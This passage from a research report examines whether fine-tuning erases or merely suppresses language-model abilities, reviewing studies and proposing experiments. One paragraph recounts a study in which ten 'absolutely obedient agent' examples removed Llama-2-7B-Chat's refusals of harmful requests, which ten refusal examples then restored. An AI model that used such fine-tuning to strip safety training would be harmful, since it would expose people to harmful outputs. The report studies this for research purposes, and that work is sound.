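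Some of this stability is unsurprising, because GRPO barely changed how often the models followed the prompt, and SFT used only 1,500 examples, with no sign that it caused the heavy forgetting seen in other studies. DPO is a stronger test because it raised the rate at which the 3B model followed the prompt over its memory from 36% to 96% on one benchmark. The top eight heads still didn't change.

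The two studies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct may disagree partly because one compares eight heads and the other about 300. The most important heads can stay the same while many weaker ones enter or leave a mask that covers half the model's heads. This would not explain why Rojas Nunez and colleagues found new specialist heads with large effects after SFT. Those heads could result from longer training, the science task or noise in a single search.

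DPO also lowered the 3B model's score on HotpotQA, a test of ordinary questions about documents, from 56.6 to 53.6. So a model can get slightly worse at another task while the leading heads for its newly trained behaviour stay the same. This is another reason to look for the circuits behind the lost abilities.

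## Whether the lost abilities are erased or only suppressed

A model may score lower after fine-tuning because training erased an ability, so that the weights no longer hold what the task requires. Or training may have suppressed the ability, so that the model still has it but no longer uses it for that prompt, perhaps because it now reasons at length about every request. Suppression can have very large effects. For example, just turning on thinking cut the released Qwen3-14B's HaluEval score by 65 points.

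If fine-tuning only suppressed an ability, a new prompt, a small edit to the weights or a little training should restore all of it, including parts that the training didn't cover. If fine-tuning erased the ability, regaining it should take about as much data as learning it did, and only the retrained parts should return. Quick recovery alone doesn't show that an ability was suppressed, because a damaged network may still contain useful pieces that let it relearn fast. Recovery is stronger evidence of suppression when the experiment rules out relearning.

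### Wrappers around old abilities

The idea that fine-tuning mostly hides abilities goes back at least to *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which studied small transformers whose abilities were known exactly. In one task, a model that could count one letter in a string had to learn to count another. In the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same number, so the model could keep counting the old letter and add a constant. Jain and colleagues call this kind of added step a wrapper. When they removed a few weights or neurons, the model went back to its old behaviour. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could still recover the old answer, and a few steps of training on the original data restored the ability.

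*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, supports the same view in larger models. They recovered some lost abilities by changing only the prompt, for example by translating it into another language. This is good evidence of suppression, since the weights stay fixed and translating the prompt doesn't teach the model how to do the task.

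Neither result rules out that fine-tuning sometimes erases abilities. Jain and colleagues used small learning rates and tasks for which the model already had a relevant ability, and under these conditions fine-tuning is more likely to add a wrapper than to erase what is underneath.

### Retraining on half of what was lost

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed a test that distinguishes recovering a lost ability from relearning it. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

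The researchers then retrained checkpoints of this model on half of the old questions, for a single pass, and tested them on the other half. Nobody can work out an invented person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that had lost these facts would have scored close to zero. Accuracy on the other half was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps of the new training and still 96% for the checkpoint from the end, which means that almost all of the facts the model seemed to have lost were suppressed rather than erased.

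Zheng and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a given task. The first 150 training steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question-answering training, which suggests that they were undoing that training. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that this alignment is mostly only a few tokens deep, which would explain why it is so easy to lose and restore.

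A second example from Zheng and colleagues is less conclusive. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient agent, it refused none. Training on ten refusals then raised its refusal rate to about 99%. Ten examples seem too few to rebuild what extensive safety training had taught, but refusing is a simple behaviour, and a model without any safety training might learn it from the same ten. Without a test of such a model, the result could still reflect fast relearning.

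### How a shared shift can hide many facts at once

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how training on new facts can hide thousands of old ones so quickly. They also used invented people, and split the possible answers to each question into two sets. The model first learned about people in group A, whose answers came from the first set, and group B, whose answers came from the second. It was then trained on new people whose answers all came from the second set. Its recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though group A never reappeared in training, and later declined slowly.

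Their explanation uses a simple model of memory in which each fact $i$ has a key $k_i$, a vector that stands for the question. All keys share a common direction $\mu$, because questions about birthplaces resemble one another, and each also has a random part $e_i$ of its own:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The random parts are almost perpendicular, so the product of two different keys is about $\alpha$. Let $h_a$ be the network's internal state for an old fact $a$, and $\bar\delta$ the average gradient of the loss with respect to the states of the new facts. Gradient descent then moves the old state at the rate

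$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

which is the same for every old fact. Since all the new answers come from one set, the errors agree on pushing probability towards that set, and every old fact moves with them.

Suppose the correct answer to an old question is Boston, with a logit of 8. Chicago, from the same set, has 5, and Denver, from the set with the new answers, has 3. A shared shift that adds 7 to Denver's logit raises it to 10, so the model answers Denver. But Boston's logit is still 3 higher than Chicago's, so the model has kept what it knew about this person, and subtracting 7 from Denver's logit restores the right answer.

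Palit and colleagues did essentially this in a trained transformer. They averaged the change in logits over all old facts of one type and subtracted that average from each fact's logits, and the collapse disappeared. An average over many people can't contain any one person's birthplace, so the subtraction could not have put the facts back. The slow decline that remained was real erosion, caused by changes specific to each fact.

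The spontaneous recovery depends on normalisation, a step in the network that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shared shift leaves little room for the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another. Learning the new facts individually requires that part, so once the model has begun to do this, further training reverses the shift. In the simple model, removing normalisation made the collapse permanent.

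They tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, using real facts it could already recall. Recall of these facts fell during training on invented people and then recovered. It also fell during training on real products and their manufacturers, but did not recover. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it.

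In both cases, however, removing the largest singular component from each matrix's update restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it might only have undone the training. Palit and colleagues therefore compared edited and unedited models with equal accuracy on the new facts. Once the model had partly learned those facts, the edited version recalled more of the old ones. The result covers one small model and short factual answers, but it is the best-controlled evidence for suppression in a pretrained model.

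In their transformer trained on invented people, a higher learning rate deepened the collapse that later reversed. Some of the extra forgetting at high learning rates in the experiments described earlier may therefore also be temporary.

### What later RL brings back

Experiments with invented facts allow clean controls, but SFT on teacher traces mainly harms instruction following and conversation. Several studies instead test whether RL can undo SFT's damage. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, trained models on a card game in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, so a solution for 1, 3, king and 6 changes from 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1 to (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

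| Model | Best score during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52 | 8.97 | 15.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.67 | 17.09 | 19.66 |

By these scores, RL regained 75% of Llama's loss (the paper gives 85%) and nearly all of Qwen's. But the test has only 234 questions, according to the follow-up study, so Qwen lost and regained just six. The loss is also measured from the best checkpoint during SFT, not from the base model, so the models may have gained part of this ability in early SFT. And the test uses a variant of the trained game rather than an unrelated skill.

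The follow-up, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), is more relevant to general abilities. Jin, Luan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning traces and then trained it with RL on mathematics problems. The starting scores match those the paper lists for the base model, so the losses here are forgetting in the usual sense.

| Test | Before SFT | After SFT | After later RL | Share of loss regained |
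|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 | 2% |
| TruthfulQA | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 | 76% |
| Safety | 74.50 | 70.10 | 72.90 | 64% |
| GPQA | 33.93 | 32.80 | 33.92 | 99% |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.14 | 65.71 | 71.43 | more than all |
| SuperGPQA | 27.65 | 26.42 | 32.10 | more than all |

The average rose from 51.11 to 54.64, which is 85% of the way back to 55.26. This overstates the recovery, because the gains on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA went well beyond the original scores. Without those two tests, RL regained 44% of the loss. (The MMLU-Pro scores all fit a sample of 70 questions, in which case SFT's loss there was a single question.)

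The recovery on TruthfulQA is unlikely to be relearning, since mathematics problems don't teach a model which popular beliefs are false. Instruction following hardly recovered, but that doesn't prove SFT had erased it. The reward was for solving mathematics problems, so RL did little to reinforce the habit of obeying instructions about format.

RL also restored less after longer SFT. In the 3-billion-parameter version, the IFEval score fell from 54.16 to 39.37 by the last SFT checkpoint, and RL then lowered it to 38.08. In the card game, RL helped Llama only if it started from the middle of SFT, when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which provides little signal when a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. So when RL fails to restore an ability, the cause may be a weak training signal rather than missing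 knowledge.

RL can also cause large losses. When Jin and colleagues ran GRPO directly on the 7B base model for 400 steps, its safety score dropped from 74.50 to 6.50 and its GPQA score from 33.93 to 15.18. Guessing would score 25 on GPQA, so the grader probably could not parse many of the answers, and the GPQA drop would again be suppression.

### Turning the weights back

To find out what SFT had changed, Jin and colleagues took weight matrices apart into singular values and singular vectors. The singular values had barely changed, by at most 0.005, while the vectors had rotated. They then put the original vectors back and kept the new values:

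$$U_{\text{SFT}}\,\Sigma_{\text{SFT}}\,V_{\text{SFT}}^{\top} \;\rightarrow\; U_0\,\Sigma_{\text{SFT}}\,V_0^{\top}$$

Doing this for the top 20% of directions, or for the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70% to 80% of the performance on the changed card game. In the reverse experiment, giving the RL model the SFT model's vectors lowered Llama's score from 16.2 to 10.6 and Qwen's from 19.8 to 19.0.

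This shows that the rotations matter, but it is weak evidence that the ability survived SFT. If the singular values are almost unchanged, restoring all the vectors nearly restores the original matrix, so the ability could come back with the old weights even if SFT had completely destroyed it. Partial restoration is more informative because it shows that the remaining SFT weights can still work with the old ones. The edit by Palit and colleagues also relies on the original weights, but it removes only one direction from each update, and they compared it with random edits and with earlier stages of training.

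### Freezing parts of the network

If SFT erases abilities by overwriting a particular part of the network, protecting that part should preserve them. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025), Rajani, Gema and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics questions with GRPO and with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Both methods changed the query and key matrices most. These determine which earlier tokens an attention head reads. SFT also changed the MLP blocks in the middle layers more than GRPO did, and earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge in those blocks. The researchers suspected that these larger changes explained SFT's losses on knowledge tests, so they repeated SFT with those blocks frozen. In another run, they trained only the query and key matrices.

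| Test | Original | GRPO | SFT | SFT, middle MLPs frozen | SFT, only queries and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| MMLU | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| IFEval | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Rajani and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Freezing the middle MLPs raised GPQA above its original score but did not help on MMLU, where protecting stored facts should have helped. The run in the last column is more informative because it left every MLP block unchanged, and the model still lost as much on MMLU and even more on IFEval. SFT can therefore cause these losses without overwriting anything the MLPs store, which fits a loss of access better than a loss of knowledge.

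The comparison between GRPO and SFT is less clear. SFT's learning rate was 50 times higher, and its weight changes were about 40 to 50 times larger, so the learning rate alone could explain the larger changes. All the tests used the system prompt from training, which asks for reasoning and an answer inside special tags. GRPO, which rewarded this format, also lowered the IFEval score by 21 points, possibly because the tags and reasoning interfered with other instructions.

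Zheng and colleagues had more success with freezing the bottom layers. On the invented biographies, this raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the model still learned over 99% of the new ones. Mixing in 20% of the old data instead raised accuracy on the old questions to 77%. In the safety experiment, freezing six layers kept the share of harmful requests that succeeded at about 1%, compared with nearly 100% without freezing. The frozen model may simply have learned less from the ten harmful examples. Freezing six layers also reduced the success rate on a fact-editing task from 62% to 51%.

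Freezing prevents a loss instead of reversing it, so even a clear success wouldn't show whether the unprotected model had lost the ability permanently.

### New skills or a new sense of when to use old ones

Another approach is to ask what the training added. Venhoff and colleagues reproduced most of RL's gains by steering the base model, but few of SFT's. The SFT result depended on model size. Steering recovered essentially none of SFT's gains for the two smallest models and about 15% to 20% for those with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Larger base models may already be capable of more of the teacher's methods, so SFT has less to add.

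Yue and colleagues reached a similar view of RL in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). When allowed many attempts per problem, base models solved more problems than their RL-trained versions, which suggests that RL mainly makes good answers more frequent. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* compares the reasoning paths of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and finds that RL narrows the range of paths while SFT widens it. Researchers still dispute whether longer RL training also creates new skills.

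If RL mostly changes when a model uses its existing skills, then the losses it causes should also be mostly suppression, and fairly easy to reverse. It is harder to draw a conclusion about SFT. Rajani and colleagues describe it as replacing old skills with new ones, but a network can learn a teacher's way of reasoning and still keep its own. The model might then use the new habit whenever both could apply, as in the case of the resignation email that never got written. The experiments with invented facts suggest that most of a sudden drop is this kind of suppression, accompanied by slower and more lasting damage. For instruction following after SFT on reasoning traces, it is still unknown how much of the loss is suppression and how much is lasting damage.

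## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Most comparisons of SFT and RL change several things at once, including who writes the answers, the learning rate and how far the model ends up from its starting point. When RL causes less forgetting in these comparisons, the result fits nearly every explanation. To tell the explanations apart, an experiment has to change one factor and hold the others fixed. The predictions in this table are inferences from each explanation, not findings.

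| Explanation | What to change, with the rest held fixed | What should happen to general abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Output distance on the new task | KL from the base model on new-task prompts | They fall as KL rises, by the same amount for every method |
| Off-policy data | Whether the current model or another source writes the answers | They fall more with another source's answers |
| Improbable tokens | The share of target tokens that the base model finds improbable | They fall more as the share rises, even if a teacher writes every answer |
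| Damage to principal directions | How much of an update of fixed size lies along those directions | They fall more as that part grows |
| Interference between tasks | The part of the update that works against old tasks | They recover without that part, but not without an unrelated part of the same size |
| Replaced features or circuits | Whether the components behind an old ability still work | They fall if these components are disabled, and recover if they are restored |
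| Suppressed abilities | The prompt, or a general shift in activations that contains no answers | They recover at once, including on questions that played no part in the change |

Some of these factors may act through others. For example, if improbable tokens do harm only by raising KL, a larger share of them will cause more forgetting when KL is free to vary, but not when KL is matched. Experiments that vary the training data are therefore worth analysing both ways.

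### Matching both new-task score and KL

Models with equal new-task scores can still differ in the learning rate and batch size used to train them, and these settings can affect how much they forget. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) compared two SFT settings for Qwen2.5-7B on tool use. The new-task scores differed by 1.03 points, or one question in 97, but the model trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches retained 9.27 points more on general tasks. The paper also retested Llama-3.1-8B trained on MMLU, the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting under SFT. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's MMLU score and lost essentially nothing on other tasks.

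This is strong evidence that training on another model's answers need not cause forgetting. It doesn't test output distance, because the gentler runs may also have stayed closer to the base model. The design below, which is proposed here, matches models on both measures:

1. Train SFT and RL models from the same checkpoint on the same prompts, with many learning rates, several batch sizes and several random seeds. Save checkpoints often.
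2. Sample one set of answers from the base model to held-out new-task prompts. Compute the probability of these answers under every checkpoint, which gives an estimate of forward KL from the same text each time.
3. Pair each SFT checkpoint with an RL checkpoint within one point of its new-task score and within 10% of its KL.
4. Only then run the general tests and compare the pairs.

Joshi and colleagues instead chose settings by the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in general scores. This is a sensible way to find a good model, and they kept separate questions for the final test when they had enough questions to do so. But this method would bias a test of mechanisms, because it favours SFT runs that happened to forget little.

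The hard part will be finding SFT and RL models with the same KL from the base model. In the small-model runs by Chen and colleagues, the KL of SFT on teacher answers was always more than ten times that of GRPO. To match them, RL would need longer or more aggressive training, and SFT would need to stay closer to the base model, for example through a lower learning rate or by mixing in the base model's own correct answers. In the toy model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), the optimum for SFT on new behaviour alone gives the old behaviour zero weight. If a share $\lambda$ of the data shows the old behaviour, the optimum gives it a weight of $\lambda$. Mixing in old answers therefore moves the optimum, while a lower learning rate only slows the approach to it. If KL determines forgetting, models at the same KL should forget equally however they were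 trained.

If the paired RL and SFT models forget equally, any harm from off-policy data comes from moving the model further. If the RL models still forget less, output distance can't be the whole explanation, but the cause could be either SFT's off-policy data or RL's penalties for wrong answers. Training a third group with online rejection sampling, which uses the model's own current answers but doesn't penalise wrong ones, would separate these two causes.

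Improbable tokens need a different comparison, in which every answer is off-policy. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Gemma forgot more broadly than Qwen after SFT because the teacher was also a Qwen model, whose solutions suited the Qwen student better. But their Gemma model had already had instruction training and so had more to lose. Training both students on traces from both a Qwen and a Gemma teacher, with the same problems and similar lengths, would distinguish these possibilities. If improbable tokens cause the damage, each student should forget less with the teacher whose text it finds more probable. If Gemma forgets more with either teacher, the mismatch is not the main cause. (This crossed design is also proposed here.)

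### Copying activations from one model to another

Cross-model activation patching runs two models on the same input and copies some activations from one into the other, whereas ordinary activation patching runs one model on two inputs. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced the cross-model method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) to find out why training on arithmetic had made LLaMA-7B better at keeping track of objects. Given a text that places seven objects in seven boxes, the original model correctly named the contents of a given box 66% of the time, and the arithmetic model 82%. The researchers copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the arithmetic model into the original. Copying the heads that fetch the object's name closed the whole gap, and copying those that pass on its position closed much of it.

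The method also works on parts of an activation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied only the directions in which a fine-tuned model's activations differed most from the base model's. Copying 16 of these directions at one layer brought the base model to about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

In both studies, fine-tuning had improved the model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied the method to a task that models often did worse after SFT, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In human–AI pairs of textbook summaries, the language model Apertus rated the AI text as more AI-like about 62% of the time before SFT and 49% after (converted from the published sensitivity scores). Copying the base model's activations into the SFT model at layer 16 of 32 raised the figure to 61% when the copied positions were those after the text,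 which contain the question and answer cue. Copying the activations of the text itself did not help at that layer, but doing so at lower layers recovered part of the loss. Simple classifiers could still read authorship from the activations, so SFT seems to have changed mainly how the model turned that information into an answer.

The same procedure could test general abilities after SFT on mathematics traces. For each layer, an experimenter would run the base and SFT models on the same prompt, replace the SFT model's activations at some positions with the base model's, and let the SFT model finish the computation. They would then do the reverse, putting the SFT model's activations into the base model, and repeat the procedure with an RL model trained from the same base. Scoring every question in a test, not just those that the SFT model newly fails, would avoid the selection effect seen in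 the feature experiments. The OLMo 3 releases include both an SFT model and a model trained by RL without SFT from the same base, which would be a convenient starting point.

Recovery alone would not show that the ability was suppressed. By the later layers, the base model's activations already contain its answer, and the SFT model may only need to write it down. The heads that closed the gap for Prakash and colleagues look directly at the word to be output. A control proposed here, adapted from the edit by Palit and colleagues, avoids copying the answer by adding only an average difference:

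$$h^{\text{SFT}}_\ell(x) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(h^{\text{base}}_\ell(x_i) - h^{\text{SFT}}_\ell(x_i)\Big)$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for question $x$, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are other questions from the same task with different answers. If this average restores the score, the SFT model still had the ability. If only the activations for the exact question restore it, a general shift is probably not suppressing the ability, although a more complicated kind of suppression could be.

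Patching can also fail for reasons unrelated to ability. Suppose the base model represents "yes" as (1, 0) and "no" as (0, 1), and fine-tuning swaps the two coordinates throughout the network. Both models answer correctly, but copying activations between them turns every "yes" into "no". Prakash and colleagues found it interesting that their models' activations were compatible, since fine-tuning could have moved the information into different directions or changed its scale.

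Drift can also produce behaviour that neither the base model nor the SFT model had. Laubrock joined the first layer of the Apertus SFT model to the remaining layers of the base model, and this hybrid ranked about 70% of the pairs correctly, more than either original. A hybrid with the first eight layers from the SFT model ranked 36% correctly, fewer than either original. On factual statements, which SFT had barely affected, the hybrids stayed close to the originals. This control is reassuring but incomplete, as Laubrock points out, because small disturbances have more effect on judgements near chance.

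Researchers often check compatibility with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if two sets of activations have the same arrangement. In Gemma 3, the median CKA at the answer position was only 0.20–0.31, so patches there may be unreliable. A high value doesn't guarantee compatibility, because CKA ignores rotations and reflections and would be 1 for the swapped coordinates above. A better check is to fit a linear map between the two models on unrelated text and see whether patches work better through it. SFT usually changes activations more than RL does, so a failed patch from the base model into the SFT model would be evidence of a lost ability only if similar patches work on tasks that SFT left intact.

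When a small addition to a model restores an ability, it is again unclear where the ability came from. *HyperRepair* (2026) attaches a side network, produced by a generator, to a frozen fine-tuned model. This restored average general scores to 93.4% of the base models' level and kept 99.5% of the scores in the newly trained domains. The result fits the suppression explanation, but the generator had learned from repairs to other models, so the side network may supply some of the missing ability.

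### Transplanting parts of the weight update

Activations show where two models differ during a computation, but a component may look important only because it gathers signals from earlier ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, therefore copy the weights of one attention head or neuron from the SFT model into the base model. They keep the input fixed and measure how much of the difference between the models this reproduces. For instruction following, the source components were mostly in early layers, while heads in the middle layers gathered their signals and passed them on.

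To study forgetting, researchers could reverse the exchange by putting base weights back into the SFT model. If the ability recovered, that would not show whether SFT had suppressed or erased it. The same is true of restoring the original singular vectors.

Testing the role of principal directions requires dividing the whole update $\Delta W$. With the top $k$ output and input directions of the original matrix in $U_k$ and $V_k$, the principal part is

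$$P = U_k U_k^\top\, \Delta W\, V_k V_k^\top,$$

and the rest is $\Delta W - P$. Simply removing each part in turn would be unfair. If the update has length 5, with a principal part of length 3 and a remainder of length 4, removing the principal part leaves the longer update. The design proposed here controls for length:

1. Rescale the two parts to the same length in every matrix and add each to a fresh copy of the base model.
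2. Do the same with parts of the update taken from random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.
3. Measure general abilities and the new task at several lengths, so that parts can also be compared at equal new-task gain.
4. Repeat the procedure with the RL update, scaled to the same lengths.

The explanation would be doubtful if the principal part of the update did no more harm than a random part with the same length and the same gain on the new task. If SFT and RL updates did equal harm at equal length, the length of SFT's update would matter more than its location.

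Masking weights during training is a useful complement to testing parts of a finished update, because one part may not work without the rest. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues let RL change only the non-principal or small weights, about 70% of the total. KL and mathematics scores changed over training much as they did in ordinary RL. They also trained with a random mask that left the same share of weights trainable in each layer, which is the right control. They judged these runs by KL and task accuracy, so a test of forgetting would add general benchmarks and SFT runs with the same masks.

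Researchers can also split the update into parts according to their effect on old tasks, estimated from the product of the update and an old task's gradient. Sun and colleagues use this kind of estimate to choose which components to test exactly. To test the interference explanation, researchers could compute gradients on half of the old-task questions, use them to remove the part of the update predicted to be harmful, and test the model on the other half. If this helped no more than removing a random part of the same length, the result would count against interference. Because the estimate is reliable only for small updates, researchers should first check that it predicts the loss at a few points between the base model and the SFT model.

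### Searching among the abilities that were lost

The studies of features and circuits mostly looked at the wrong tasks for explaining forgetting. Shi and colleagues selected features from questions that RL had newly solved, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues searched for circuits on the newly trained science questions. The search should begin with a task on which the SFT model has got worse:

1. Find the features or components that the base model uses for that task, with half of the questions. Repeat the search with new random seeds and resampled questions, and keep those that recur.
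2. Repeat it in the SFT and RL models on identical text. The overlap between searches within one model shows how much disagreement comes from the method alone.
3. Run the base model's circuit inside each fine-tuned model, on the other half of the questions.
4. Disable these components in the base model, and restore their base activations in the SFT model. Do the same with random components from the same layers, with changes of the same size.

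This report proposes the combination, but Prakash and colleagues show how informative step 3 can be. The 72 heads that tracked objects in LLaMA-7B reached 73% accuracy inside the model trained on arithmetic, compared with 82% for the whole arithmetic model. Ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each position averaged about 1%. A separate search in the arithmetic model found a circuit of 175 heads, so comparing circuit sizes alone would have made the change look much larger than it was.

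If the base model's circuit still works inside the SFT model, something other than lost components must be preventing the model from using the ability. If the circuit fails there but works in the RL model, replaced components become a credible cause. The last step would still need to test whether restoring them helps more than restoring random components.

The search for features should also cover more than one layer. Shi and colleagues trained their crosscoders on the middle layer of each model, so they would miss changes near the output. Crosscoders also often label features "lost" when they are not, so candidate features need the checks for this error.

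### Scoring probabilities as well as written answers

Cheng and colleagues scored two of their tasks by the probabilities of the candidate answers, which removes the effect of format. Grading every question by both probability and written answer would show how much of a drop comes from format. For models that normally think first, Laubrock closes the thinking block while it is still empty, so the next word has to be the answer.

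Probability scores need controls too. Laubrock averages over both orders of the answer options and excludes conditions from the statistical comparisons when the model gives the two answers less than 30% of its probability combined. A general preference for one answer can also hide an ability. Suppose a model's log-odds of "True" over "False" are −1 for true statements and −3 for false ones. It answers "False" every time and gets half of a balanced test right, yet it ranks every true statement above every false one. Reporting how well the model ranks true statements above false ones, alongside its accuracy, would distinguish a shifted preference from a lost ability to tell them apart.

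Classifiers trained on the activations can add a third measurement, but they can overstate what a model could do. On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", a classifier separated true from false perfectly in the Apertus base model. The model's own answers ranked only about 27% of the pairs correctly, and SFT raised this to 100%. The base model had the information but didn't use it properly. A successful classifier is therefore evidence of suppression only if the base model could also do the task.

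Instruction following is harder to score this way because it has no short list of possible answers. One option, proposed here, is to write pairs of responses that differ only in whether they follow an instruction. For the resignation email, one version would have its title in double angle brackets and the other would not. The test would compare the probabilities of the two versions under the base, SFT and RL models. Both versions would need the same style and nearly the same length, or the SFT model's bias toward its teacher's wording could distort the result.

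If a model's scores hold up when measured by the probabilities it assigns to answers but collapse when it writes the answers out, damaged knowledge is a poor explanation. If both scores fall, and neither changing the prompt nor adjusting activations by their average shift restores them, suppression becomes less likely. Probability scoring takes far less compute than the other tests and is worth doing first, because a search for damaged weights or missing circuits may otherwise find only the model's habit of thinking for too long.
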